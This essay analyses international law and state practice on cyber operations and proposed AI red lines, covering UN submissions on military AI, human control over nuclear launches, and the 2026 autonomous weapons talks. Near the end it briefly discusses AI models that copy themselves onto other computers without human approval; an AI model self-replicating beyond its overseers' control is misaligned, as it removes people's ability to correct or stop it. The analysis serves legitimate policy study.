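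The handbook lists China as having a position, but China maintains that the application of specific bodies of law, including self-defence and state responsibility, is unclear until there is international consensus. According to EU Cyber Direct, a research project on cyber diplomacy, Chinese delegations have also warned that too much emphasis on the laws of war could legitimise cyber conflict. They are sceptical of regional efforts to develop a common understanding and want a universal consensus. China has stated this reasoned stance openly, so it is not silent. But requiring universal consensus gives every state a veto, which could keep the specific rules unsettled for as long as silence would.

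### Silence about particular incidents

In a national position, a government says what the law is. To apply the law to an incident, it also has to say that a particular state did a particular thing and broke the law by doing it. Governments often name the state and what it did without saying that the act was unlawful.

Canada's position, in a passage reproduced by the Cyber Law Toolkit, distinguishes three kinds of attribution. Technical attribution identifies who carried out the operation, political attribution publicly denounces the culprit, and legal attribution establishes that a state is responsible under international law. In GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a group of Chinese and European experts stressed that only legal attribution can establish an internationally wrongful act. A government can therefore accuse Russia or China of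 hacking, even repeatedly, without alleging a breach of international law.

States have had many opportunities to break their silence. *Cyberattacks, Modern Sovereignty Violations, and the Disadvantage to Developing States* reports 123 state-sponsored cyber operations in 2023 alone. Yet as of January 2026, influential governments, above all those of the United States and Britain, were still avoiding formal legal attribution.

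Publishing a general position does not seem to have changed states' habit of leaving international law out of their accusations. In July 2020 the United States, Britain and Canada accused Russian intelligence of targeting research on COVID-19 vaccines. By then the United States had been explaining its legal views for eight years and Britain for two. Hollis noted in the Inter-American Juridical Committee report that these accusations did not mention international law, and that most accusations were like this. Britain's October 2018 charge that Russia had flouted international law in some unspecified way was the exception.

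Legally attributing a cyber operation to a state is difficult. When private hackers carry out an operation, the usual test requires that the state had effective control over it, which is hard to show if officials only encouraged or tolerated the hackers. No authoritative rule sets how much proof an accuser needs, so the accused can always dismiss the evidence as insufficient. Governments also disagree about which operations are unlawful.

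None of these obstacles explains the vaccine accusations very well. Effective control is irrelevant when the hackers work for an intelligence service, because a state is responsible for its own organs. The accusers were evidently satisfied with their evidence, and Canada holds that a state has no duty to publish it. As for disagreement about the rules, the UK government said in 2021 that different views on sovereignty should not stop states from deciding whether particular situations are unlawful and reaching common conclusions. Britain could therefore have made a legal accusation under a rule it accepts, or explained that the operation broke none of them.

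It is fair to call this a choice, and probably a strategic one, but it is less certain that governments make it to protect their own hacking. A government that plans nothing stronger than sanctions has little use for a legal accusation, which matters mainly if the victim wants to take countermeasures or claim compensation. A wish to avoid escalation could also produce the same wording. On the other hand, the officials who spoke to Hollis said they were reluctant to make even general statements because they wanted freedom to operate. That worry should apply more strongly to incidents, because calling a specific operation unlawful makes it awkward to carry out a similar one.

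Silence about incidents also makes the general positions less useful. Most NATO allies, for instance, would decide case by case whether an operation violates sovereignty, unless its effects are negligible or plainly serious. This test is sensible, but it becomes specific only if governments announce how they decided actual cases.

Suppose a state has published the view that a serious loss of functionality violates its sovereignty. A foreign agency then disables the state's tax office for a week, and the government condemns "malicious activity" and imposes sanctions without saying whether the operation violated its sovereignty. The published position and the protest make it hard to argue that the state has accepted such operations. But other governments still do not know whether the state considers a week without a tax office serious enough to be a violation, and the next victim cannot cite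 the case as a precedent.

Biggio and Kastelic recommend that states share legal analyses of real incidents as well as invented ones. Officials consulted for the handbook said that national positions neglect evidence and compensation, among other subjects. A victim state would need to understand both before it could bring a claim.

According to Just Security, some states have been seeking legal advice on whether to bring claims against other states over cyber operations that significantly affected their infrastructure or population. Many likely defendants would refuse to accept an international court's jurisdiction. But a government that did get to court would have to identify the obligation the other state had broken, not just call the operation "malicious".

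## The case that AI red lines will meet the same silence

Governments have learned to publish general legal views on cyber operations while saying little about particular incidents. They could easily do the same with AI red lines. The countries that lead in AI have the most to lose from a firm rule, AI changes faster than diplomats can define it, and armies keep much of their use of it secret.

The best record of what governments have said so far is UN Secretary-General António Guterres's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), which summarises and reprints the views of 31 states and the European Union. It covers only military uses and leaves autonomous weapons mostly to other UN talks.

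### Familiar incentives

Governments were frank about wanting the advantages of military AI. Germany's armed forces are looking into it as a way to gain superiority in information, decision-making and effectiveness. The Netherlands named speed and scale as the main benefits, but warned that both could also cause unintended escalation and make conflicts deadlier. This is a version of Mačák's glass house dilemma, because a government would like its own software to find targets faster than an enemy can react, but would also like a rule that slows down the enemy's software.

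Governments also tend to prefer limits that would restrict other countries. China asked all countries, and the major powers above all, not to seek absolute military superiority through AI, a limit that would constrain the leading country most. Lithuania, which borders Russia, argued against excessive restrictions, especially if "irresponsible States" refuse to accept any. Canada worried that most states would respect agreed guardrails while others ignored them, and a government that expects its rivals to cheat has little reason to commit itself first.

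The pace of change in AI gives states a respectable reason to wait. South Korea called it premature to create binding rules before states agree on what responsible military AI is. Israel noted that people still understand the concept of AI in several ways. El Salvador wants binding treaties eventually, but thinks the technology is developing faster than the law and would start with standards of responsible behaviour. Each position is reasonable today, but a government could repeat it every year for as long as AI keeps improving.

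Secrecy may matter even more with AI than it did with hacking. Switzerland pointed out that a permissive reading of the law, such as a broad definition of a lawful target, can enter a military system through its design or training data. Used at scale, such a system could gradually weaken the protection of civilians.

Suppose an army sets its targeting software to accept more civilian deaths per strike than other armies would. Foreign governments can see the strikes but not the settings, so they have no legal interpretation to respond to, and their silence has no legal significance. The army gets used to its interpretation and may fight a whole war on that basis before anyone else learns of it.

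### Who replied

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI on 24 December 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The resolution called for the views of every member state, and the office wrote to all of them on 12 February 2025. The resulting report reprints the replies that arrived by 11 April.

The United States replied, although its submission is not in the report. That submission, like Canada's, is undated and is filed with the late ones in the disarmament office's online library. Australia (2025) replied on 7 August. In total, at least 34 of the 193 member states replied, a lower rate than Hollis achieved with the OAS questionnaire on cyber operations.

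The United Nations draft resolution requesting states' views, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024), listed 22 sponsors, but only eleven of them replied in time for the report. Brazil, Denmark, Kenya and Turkey were among those that did not. Egypt was the only African state in the report, although the African Union had agreed on a detailed common position on cyber operations the year before.

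### What governments treated as existing law

The resolution affirmed that international law applies to "matters governed by it" throughout the life of a military AI system. Hardly any government could disagree with that, because it is nearly circular. Like the 2013 UN statement that international law applies in cyberspace, it leaves open how the law applies. Guterres acknowledged in the United Nations report that important questions about this remain unresolved.

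The table sorts 17 of the 34 replies by the most specific thing each government said about existing law, leaving out proposals for new law. The 17 include the replies of all five permanent members of the Security Council.

| Most specific statement about existing law | States |
|---|---|
| Names a treaty ban, or the review of new weapons for legality | Australia, Austria, France, Germany, New Zealand, Norway |
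| Names general rules on attacks, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants | India, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States |
| Says that international law, or a branch of it, applies | Canada, China, Japan, Netherlands, Russia, Singapore |
| Says it is too early to claim that existing law fully applies | Iran |

New Zealand came closest to stating a red line as law. It said that the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons already cover the use of AI to develop such weapons, so "AI must not be used to this end". Both treaties define the banned weapons by their purpose instead of a fixed list of substances, so a toxin made for hostile use is illegal no matter how its makers designed it. Germany cited the same treaties and described how AI could help someone break them, but promised only to assess the problem and introduce possible regulations.

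The red line against biological weapons is older than AI, and New Zealand only had to apply it. It was also easy to state, because no government claims a right to make such weapons. If governments are specific mainly when they give up nothing, their clarity about biological weapons is weak evidence of how they will treat a limit on something they want.

Austria and Australia cited Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before using it. Norway described the same duty without naming the article, and France said that such reviews apply fully to military AI, though the methods will have to change. This legal obligation is procedural. Governments must review whether a system is lawful, but the rule does not specify which systems are lawful, and governments seldom have to publish their conclusions.

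Britain said that using any system that fails to satisfy the principles of distinction, necessity, humanity and proportionality would violate international law. The same is true of any weapon, including a rifle. To turn this statement into a red line, Britain would have to say which kinds of AI system fail the test.

Egypt, Mexico and Pakistan called for a binding prohibition on weapons that operate without human control. But asking for a ban is not the same as claiming that one already exists, and a rival could cite the request as evidence that none does. Mexico partly protected itself against this by also arguing that autonomous weapons are incompatible with the existing law of armed conflict.

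Mexico added that nobody should interpret the word "responsible", which appears in most declarations on military AI, as tacit acceptance of autonomous, AI-enabled military capabilities. Other governments could usefully copy this sentence. Like a victim's short note of protest after a cyber operation, it takes almost no effort and makes it very hard to argue later that Mexico acquiesced.

### The nuclear test case

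A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons ought to be the easiest new red line to agree on, because few people want a machine to make that decision. Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that the decision "be made by humans, not machines". South Korea and Chile called human control crucial, and New Zealand called it essential.

All the states thought to have nuclear weapons except North Korea replied to the UN, but only Britain and Pakistan discussed those weapons. The replies from the United States, Russia, China, France, India and Israel do not mention them. The American and French omissions are surprising because, as Japan noted in its reply, both countries had joined Britain in 2022 in committing to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. They could have repeated that commitment without giving anything up.

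Even the supportive statements are not clearly about law. Britain said that it "will ensure" human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, which is a promise about its own conduct, not a view of what the law requires. Indonesia said that nuclear-armed states "must" keep meaningful human control but did not cite a legal rule, although it holds that any use of nuclear weapons is unlawful.

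Pakistan made the most concrete proposal. It wants the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva, to work on both a commitment not to replace human judgment in nuclear decisions and a ban on using AI to target nuclear command systems. The Conference decides by consensus, so one unwilling member could block both measures.

### Open objections from Washington and Moscow

The two largest nuclear powers are a partial exception to the prediction of silence, because both said that states should not adopt new limits on military AI.

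The United States argued that a weapon is lawful unless some rule prohibits it, and that limits on a state's right to develop or use new weapons "cannot and should not be presumed". Paul Ney had relied on the same presumption for cyber operations in 2020, but the United States went further on AI by claiming that state practice reflects recognition of it as a legitimate means of warfare. It said in support that armed forces have used computers in warfare for decades "without legal controversy", with examples ranging from the fire-control computers on Second World War ships to the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems.

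This is very close to an argument from acquiescence, and it shows how governments can use silence about AI. But taken literally, the claim is modest, since hardly anyone thinks that AI is illegal in war as such. The United States also accepted that the ordinary rules on attacks apply to it. States that never objected to Patriot batteries shooting down missiles have not accepted software that recommends which people to kill, because the two uses differ in legally important ways, above all in the danger to civilians.

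If the United States keeps repeating this claim, governments that think some military uses of AI are already unlawful will have good reason to say which ones.

Russia saw "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions on AI-based weapons, or for adapting the law of armed conflict to them. It accepted that humans should have control over such weapons but wanted each state to decide how. It also thought it premature to agree even on norms for "responsible" use. The United States and Russia, which agree on little else about security, both dismissed "meaningful human control", the standard that many other governments favour. The United States called it vague, and Russia said that such concepts generally have no legal bearing. The two states probably share this objection because both have large arsenals and want to automate parts of them.

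Open objection damages a proposed red line more than silence would. Two of the states most involved in military AI have now publicly opposed new restrictions, and if a rule formed anyway, each could try to claim an exemption as a persistent objector. Other states do at least know where these two governments stand.

China was more ambiguous. It said that weapons systems should remain under human control and that military AI must comply with international law, and it called for governance based on "broad consensus". It did not say whether a weapon outside human control would be illegal.

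### Voluntary declarations and a smaller summit

Much of the diplomacy on military AI has produced voluntary standards, as diplomacy on cyber operations did in 2015. The United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by March 2025. It lists ten measures, such as testing systems rigorously and training personnel. Lithuania, a strong supporter, described it as a set of principles that are not legally binding.

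A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023, where the Netherlands and 57 other countries agreed on a call to action. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments attending signed the declaration. The United States and China attended but did not sign. Russia had already dismissed the summits as divisive and unrepresentative.

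A government's refusal to sign a voluntary text is a discouraging sign for anyone hoping that voluntary standards will become law. It is not a legal opinion, though, and governments have many reasons not to sign, including dislike of the host's wording. In the cyber talks, the major powers at least accepted the 2015 norms, although they later neglected them.

The UN process is also moving slowly. Guterres recommended a dedicated, comprehensive process on military AI. The United States, which had sponsored the 2024 draft under the previous president, now called a new UN regulatory process inappropriate. In December 2025 the General Assembly settled for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, followed by a "written factual summary", according to UNODA. Still, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that global efforts on AI and security broadened and deepened during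 2025. As with cyber operations, there is plenty of discussion about AI, but much less about what the law forbids.

### Experts and officials speak first

Most of the pressure for limits on advanced civilian AI has come from people who do not speak for governments. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates, AI researchers and former heads of state. The organisers' examples included bans on AI control of nuclear launches, on mass surveillance, and on systems that can copy themselves without human approval. Guterres and Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made their own appeals in 2026.

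None of this is state practice or opinio juris. A former president's signature does not commit the country they once led, and UN officials cannot state a member government's legal view. But if a foreign ministry replied to such an appeal by stating whether international law already forbids self-copying systems, that reply would count.

Governments and 18 organisations sent the UN their views on military AI. The organisations included Microsoft, the International Committee of the Red Cross and a dozen civil society groups. One of the most legally detailed submissions came from the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an expert body that monitors the continent's main human rights treaty. It argued that the treaty gives all peoples a right to peace and security, and that states therefore have a positive duty to ensure that AI does not contribute to conflict. It also said that military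 AI must comply with a principle of transparency. Few governments went nearly as far, and almost none of the African states that belong to the treaty sent a reply of their own.

Legal scholars have again started before governments. The *West Point Manual* is an expert project on the law governing AI in warfare, as the *Tallinn Manual* was for cyber operations. It could shape governments' positions in the same way, especially if they have not written down their own views before they read it.

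Of the governments that wrote to the UN, New Zealand most clearly endorsed a specific red line as law, in its statement on biological and chemical weapons. None said that existing law limits what an AI system may be capable of, such as copying itself. But the UN had asked about military uses, so this is weak evidence of what governments think about civilian systems.

### Inattention or strategy

The wording of the UN's question weakens the whole comparison with cyber operations. In its resolution, the UN asked governments for views on "opportunities and challenges" for international peace and security. It did not ask which uses of AI are illegal or give governments a list of proposed red lines to accept or reject. A diplomat could therefore answer the question without mentioning the law and without hiding anything. Hollis asked precise legal questions about cyber operations, so a failure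 to answer them revealed more.

Governments also had only about two months to reply in time for the report, and the General Assembly had first taken up the subject the previous year. El Salvador said that Latin American and Caribbean countries lag behind in the relevant technology and skills and need to develop national positions before they can take an active part in the debate. Britain, which has far more expertise, thought that collective understanding of military AI was still low. Lack of time, staff or interest is enough to explain why most of the roughly 160 silent states sent nothing.

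This explanation is less convincing for the few leading military powers. The American and Russian replies are long and careful, and both include a legal argument against new restrictions, so both states had evidently thought about the law. It is harder to believe that they forgot about nuclear weapons, although they may have preferred to discuss those in another forum.

Even deliberate silence would have little legal effect, because on most proposed red lines, such as a ban on self-copying AI, no state has yet claimed either that the conduct is forbidden or that it has a right to engage in it. Other states therefore have no claim to accept by staying silent.

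A more specific question would help distinguish strategic silence from inattention. The General Assembly could ask each member whether existing international law allows a state to leave a nuclear launch decision to a machine. A government that had never considered the question could work out an answer in about a year, so refusing to answer after that would be much harder to excuse.

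## The case that AI will not repeat the cyber pattern

Governments have been answering specific questions about autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Once someone activates these weapons, they select and attack targets without further human intervention. A drone sent to search a valley and destroy any tank it finds is an autonomous weapon, unlike one that a pilot steers into a tank. Governments have answered these questions even though the weapons are useful and easy to keep secret and the technology is changing quickly, which suggests that those conditions are not enough to keep governments silent.

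States have discussed autonomous weapons at length and disagreed about them. The UN Secretary-General's 2024 report on these weapons drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). Only about 34 states replied to the broader question about military AI the following year. The first figure slightly overstates engagement because it includes joint submissions, and signing a group's paper takes less work than writing one. Still, the difference suggests that governments respond more readily when the question is narrow and they have had time to think about it.

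### The talks since 2014

Most of the discussion has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or limits particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its members held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, and a formal group of government experts first met in 2017.

In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. A review conference in 2021 could not agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 the members told the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which allowed work to continue without anyone conceding that the result would be binding.

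The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, also took up autonomous weapons. Its disarmament committee adopted a first resolution in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. Computer Weekly listed Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as the opponents, and China and Israel among the abstainers. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW to finish its elements with a view to future negotiations, and 156 states backed it in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support recovered to 163 states in October 2026, according to the group's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

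These votes are evidence of wide concern, but a state can vote for a resolution that encourages talks and then resist every proposal made during those talks.

### Banning some systems and restricting the rest

Most supporters of a treaty favour a "two-tier approach", in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict how armies use the others.

Proposals differ on what the ban should cover. One version covers only weapons that cannot be used in line with existing humanitarian law, such as a system unable to tell soldiers from civilians. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a special role in the laws of war, has favored a broader ban that would also cover systems whose effects the user cannot adequately predict and all systems that target people.

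The restrictions would apply to all other autonomous weapons. An army might have to use such a weapon only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only in a set area for a set length of time, supervised by a person who can step in and switch it off.

A sentry gun on a closed border that fired only at armed enemy soldiers and never made a mistake would probably be lawful under the narrower ban, because it would distinguish soldiers from civilians. The ICRC would still prohibit it, because a machine would be choosing which people to shoot. The narrower ban mostly restates existing law, while the ICRC is asking for a new rule.

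### Whether existing law is enough

Russia and the United States argue that a treaty would add little or nothing because, whatever the weapon, humanitarian law already forbids attacks that do not distinguish between civilians and combatants or that would cause excessive civilian harm. The argument has force, since an autonomous weapon that fires at anything warm is already illegal. Rules written for one generation of technology can also become outdated, and a poorly designed ban might prohibit a system that would have killed fewer civilians than the artillery it replaced.

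Most governments at the 2026 review conference disagreed. They held that states had not designed the laws of war for automated targeting decisions, according to Jurist, a legal news service. A commander has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage for each particular attack. When the weapon picks its target hours after launch, it isn't obvious who makes that judgment, or on what information. Existing law requires the attack to be proportionate but does not specify how much a human must know or decide.

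Russia has stated a view of what the law is, which most victims of cyber operations never did. That view also commits Russia, because a government that says existing law is sufficient can hardly claim later that its own autonomous weapons fall outside that law.

### The November 2026 review conference

In September 2026 the CCW's expert group agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what should follow the group's work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to launch negotiations on a legally binding protocol, to finish by 2028. The United States wanted a five-year process towards a non-binding text.

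*Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reports that the first day was spent on procedure after Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the right of observers, including the European Union, to speak. Løvold had predicted the objection a day earlier in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026), warning that the conference could lose a day or more of substantive debate.

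Once the debate began, support for binding rules was broad. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters at the midpoint, though Jurist describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The count comes from an advocacy coalition, and states open to negotiating may still be quite hesitant. But Reuters reported a similar number, about 100, in *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026), which also named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules.

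The CCW decides by consensus, so a single objector could stop the 98 states. A two-thirds majority of the CCW's 128 parties would take 86 votes, which the 98 states would have exceeded if all of them were parties.

The most detailed account of what happened next comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the tone of the article shows it. The successive drafts nevertheless make the bargaining easy to follow:

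| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law and, "where appropriate", develop further rules |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol |
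| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" mattered to the treaty's supporters because it described what they wanted the treaty to do. Deen (2026) reported in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Guterres had used the phrase in a video message to the conference.

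Under the final decision, the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether states should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, defended the decision as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

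The pessimistic reading seems closer to the truth. The 2023 mandate said "consider and formulate", which was also one of the options on Thursday, so "elaborate" is a small advance on repeating the old wording. But the parties have still not settled the central question from 2023, whether the instrument will be binding, and each of them can still veto any answer.

### Ambiguity by agreement

Both camps can accept the word "instrument" because each can read it differently. Under the adopted wording, Austria can correctly tell its parliament that work on a treaty text has begun, while Russia can correctly say that it never agreed to negotiate.

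Britain's accusation against Russia in 2018 was also vague, but Britain chose its words alone and left other governments to guess which rule it had in mind. In Geneva, states first said what they wanted, found that they could not agree, and adopted vague words to keep the talks going. Their positions are therefore fairly well known, even though the joint text is ambiguous.

The mandate should therefore not be treated as acquiescence by either side. Supporters of a treaty settled for "elaborate" without accepting that autonomous weapons are lawful, and Russia joined the consensus without accepting new prohibitions. Each had made its view known, so consent cannot be inferred from silence. For the same reason, the mandate is very weak evidence of what states think the law requires. It concerns the preparation of a future document, and its drafters removed the only words that described what that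 document would contain.

Consensus diplomacy does hide some states' positions. The final bargaining took place in a closed meeting, and several of the objections are public only because someone in the room described them. A government may also share Russia's view but leave Russia to object. Perhaps thirty parties attracted much less attention than the 98 states on one side and the few vocal opponents on the other, and some of them may well have welcomed that.

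### Human control over nuclear weapons

The nuclear powers have also said more elsewhere than in their replies to the UN. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had made a similar commitment with Britain and France in 2022, but this was the first time it had done so with China.

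The Lima statement was political. The presidents did not say that international law requires human control, and they did not agree on a way to verify it. The statement still has some value as a public standard, because either government would now find it embarrassing to announce an automated launch system.

States soon divided over a broader text, a 2025 General Assembly resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and communications systems. Its operative paragraphs, reproduced in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), begin with a demand that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted against it in committee.

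This may be consistent with what the presidents said in Lima, which concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly's demand extends to all command and communications systems, which could include software that sorts satellite images or routes messages. A government might keep the launch decision in human hands and still want to automate those tasks.

The voting record fits this reading but does not prove it. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* lists separate votes on one preambular paragraph and on the fourth operative paragraph, but none on the first operative paragraph, which demands human control. States that wanted to object to particular passages were apparently concerned with other ones. A vote against the whole resolution is therefore poor evidence that a state claims a right to let machines launch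 nuclear weapons.

States have publicly committed to human control and argued over a wider resolution, but they have still said very little about whether the law requires any of this. A nuclear power could change that with one sentence giving its legal view, but none of the statements described here includes one.

### Refusal in the open

The United States has become steadily more open about refusing international limits on AI. Even its voluntary Political Declaration on military AI, launched under Biden, was cautious. The February 2023 version called on states to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, but that provision was gone by November, when other governments formally joined.

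The declaration recommended restraint, but two years later the United States was voting against resolutions that recommended little more than further discussion. After supporting a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024, it opposed a similar one in 2025, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Klare reports the American explanation that the text could lead to a "global governance regime" that would put an important technology under central control. This objection was exaggerated, since the resolution's main practical step was a three-day meeting.

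President Donald Trump stated the policy more bluntly on 19 November 2026, the same day that negotiators in Geneva put the word "negotiate" in brackets. Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Trump was speaking about AI in general, and the remark is not a legal opinion. A president can oppose a new rule as bad policy while accepting every existing rule. But the remark does show that the United States is stating its position on AI openly, whereas in the years after Stuxnet other governments had to infer from American conduct whether Washington wanted firmer rules on hacking.

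Open refusal is worse than silence for anyone who wants a treaty soon, but it is easier to respond to. Supporters know which states they have to persuade or proceed without, and they can answer the reasons given. For example, a state that takes the American worry about centralised control seriously could propose a short ban that creates no new institution, and see whether the United States still objects.

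### Does asking for a treaty concede that no rule exists?

Like Egypt, Mexico and Pakistan when they asked the UN for a ban, the 98 states risk having their request cited as evidence that no rule exists yet.

The International Court of Justice gave some support to this kind of reasoning in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Year after year, the General Assembly had adopted resolutions that asked for a convention banning their use and recalled an earlier declaration that such use was unlawful. The court took these requests as a sign that a large part of the world wanted a specific prohibition, not as proof that one existed. It also pointed to the many negative votes and abstentions, and to some states' continuing reliance on nuclear deterrence.

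States often write treaties to spell out an existing rule or to add courts and penalties. Genocide is the best example. In 1946 the General Assembly affirmed that genocide was already a crime under international law, and in the same resolution asked for work on a convention. In the first article of the 1948 Genocide Convention, the parties "confirm" that genocide is a crime. Nobody sensibly argues that genocide was lawful until the convention came into force.

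The implications of a state's request for a treaty therefore depend on the reasons it gives. Saying that a treaty is needed because the law does not cover these weapons is a fairly damaging concession, but a state can avoid it by arguing, along the lines Mexico has, that the weapons are already unlawful and a treaty should say so in detail. The majority view that Jurist reports, that states did not design existing law for automated targeting, falls between these positions because it could mean either that the law contains a gap or only that it is hard to apply.

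The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) looks forward to negotiations and also affirms that international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. Russia, Iran and the United States had asked for separate votes on parts of the text. Reaching Critical Will records 147 votes in favour, none against and nine abstentions on the paragraph containing this affirmation. After that vote, it would be difficult to argue that states asked for a treaty because they thought existing law did not cover autonomous weapons.

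But the affirmation protects only what existing law already contains. It helps against a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, though much less against the accurate sentry gun, because no widely accepted rule forbids a machine from choosing a lawful human target. The treaty's supporters are probably asking for new law on that point, and they would do better to admit it than to claim that the rule already exists.

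The opponents face a similar problem. Under one draft from the November talks, the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, adding new rules only where necessary. Løvold treats this as a further dilution, and it did narrow what the text could achieve. But a document that codifies existing law describes rules that already bind every state, including those that never join. A government that might prefer codification to avoid new obligations would still be agreeing to a more detailed account of its existing ones.

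### Clear on the principle, vague on the standard

A state can speak openly about human control without saying what the term means. Neither "meaningful human control" nor the Pentagon's alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment", specifies when the human must decide or how much they must know.

Suppose a commander checks that no civilians live in an area of ten square kilometres, then releases fifty drones over it for an hour, programmed to destroy any armoured vehicle. Two governments could have voted for every General Assembly resolution on the subject and still disagree about whether this is meaningful control. One might think it is, because a human chose the target type, the place and the time, while the other might think that a person must approve each strike.

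Twenty minutes later, a drone mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle and kills the driver. The first government calls this a tragic error within a lawful attack, while the second calls it a breach of the rule on human control. Years of public support for the principle would not show which government was right.

China has shown how a state can support a ban on autonomous weapons while giving up almost nothing. In a 2022 working paper, it distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones and listed five characteristics of the unacceptable kind, including having no human involvement during the mission and being impossible to stop once started. On the natural reading, a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable. Few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off, so this ban would not cover most of the autonomous weapons they are likely to build.

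This is ambiguity, or in China's case a narrow definition, rather than silence, but it could do some of the same damage. In 2013 governments agreed that international law applied to cyber operations, then spent years avoiding the details. "Meaningful human control" could become another phrase that all governments endorse because they don't have to apply it. The two-tier proposal is more promising because a government can check limits on area, duration and type of target in its own orders.

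Armies and courts have given some content to the vague standard of "excessive" civilian harm by arguing about particular attacks, and a vague standard of human control could gain content in the same way. Governments would first have to start discussing actual uses of autonomous weapons, and the cyber record gives little reason to expect that they will. The Straits Times reports that armed forces have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. ABC News reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts. Neither report mentions a government at the conference accusing another of having used such a weapon illegally.

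Such an accusation would be hard to make, because from the ground a drone that chose its own target looks much like one that a pilot guided. A government whose citizens died in the strike can condemn it without knowing which kind of drone was used, so the easiest course will be to denounce the deaths and not mention autonomy.

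## Whether custom can form around AI red lines

Governments may keep quiet about AI red lines, as they did about hacking, or argue about them in the open, as they have about autonomous weapons. Either way, a red line becomes customary law only if enough states visibly follow it because they think the law requires it. That is unusually hard with AI because companies build most of the advanced systems and can keep them private, and the leading companies are mostly American or Chinese.

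### When a company's conduct becomes state practice

An AI company that trains a model able to copy itself onto other computers neither breaks customary law, which binds states, nor helps to form it. A customary red line against self-copying systems would have to require governments not to build them and to stop companies on their territory from building them. Evidence of the second duty would have to come from how governments treat those companies.

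A statute that bans AI models able to copy themselves is clear state practice, but a licence for such a model is equally official and is evidence against a prohibition. If a ministry tests a model, finds that it can copy itself and approves it anyway, the ministry has acted as if no international rule prohibited this. The same goes for an army that buys the model. Toleration is harder to classify. Inaction counts only if it is deliberate, so a government that has never heard of the model has not tolerated it in the legal sense. Officials who read the test results and leave the company alone come closer to toleration, though they may lack the power to intervene.

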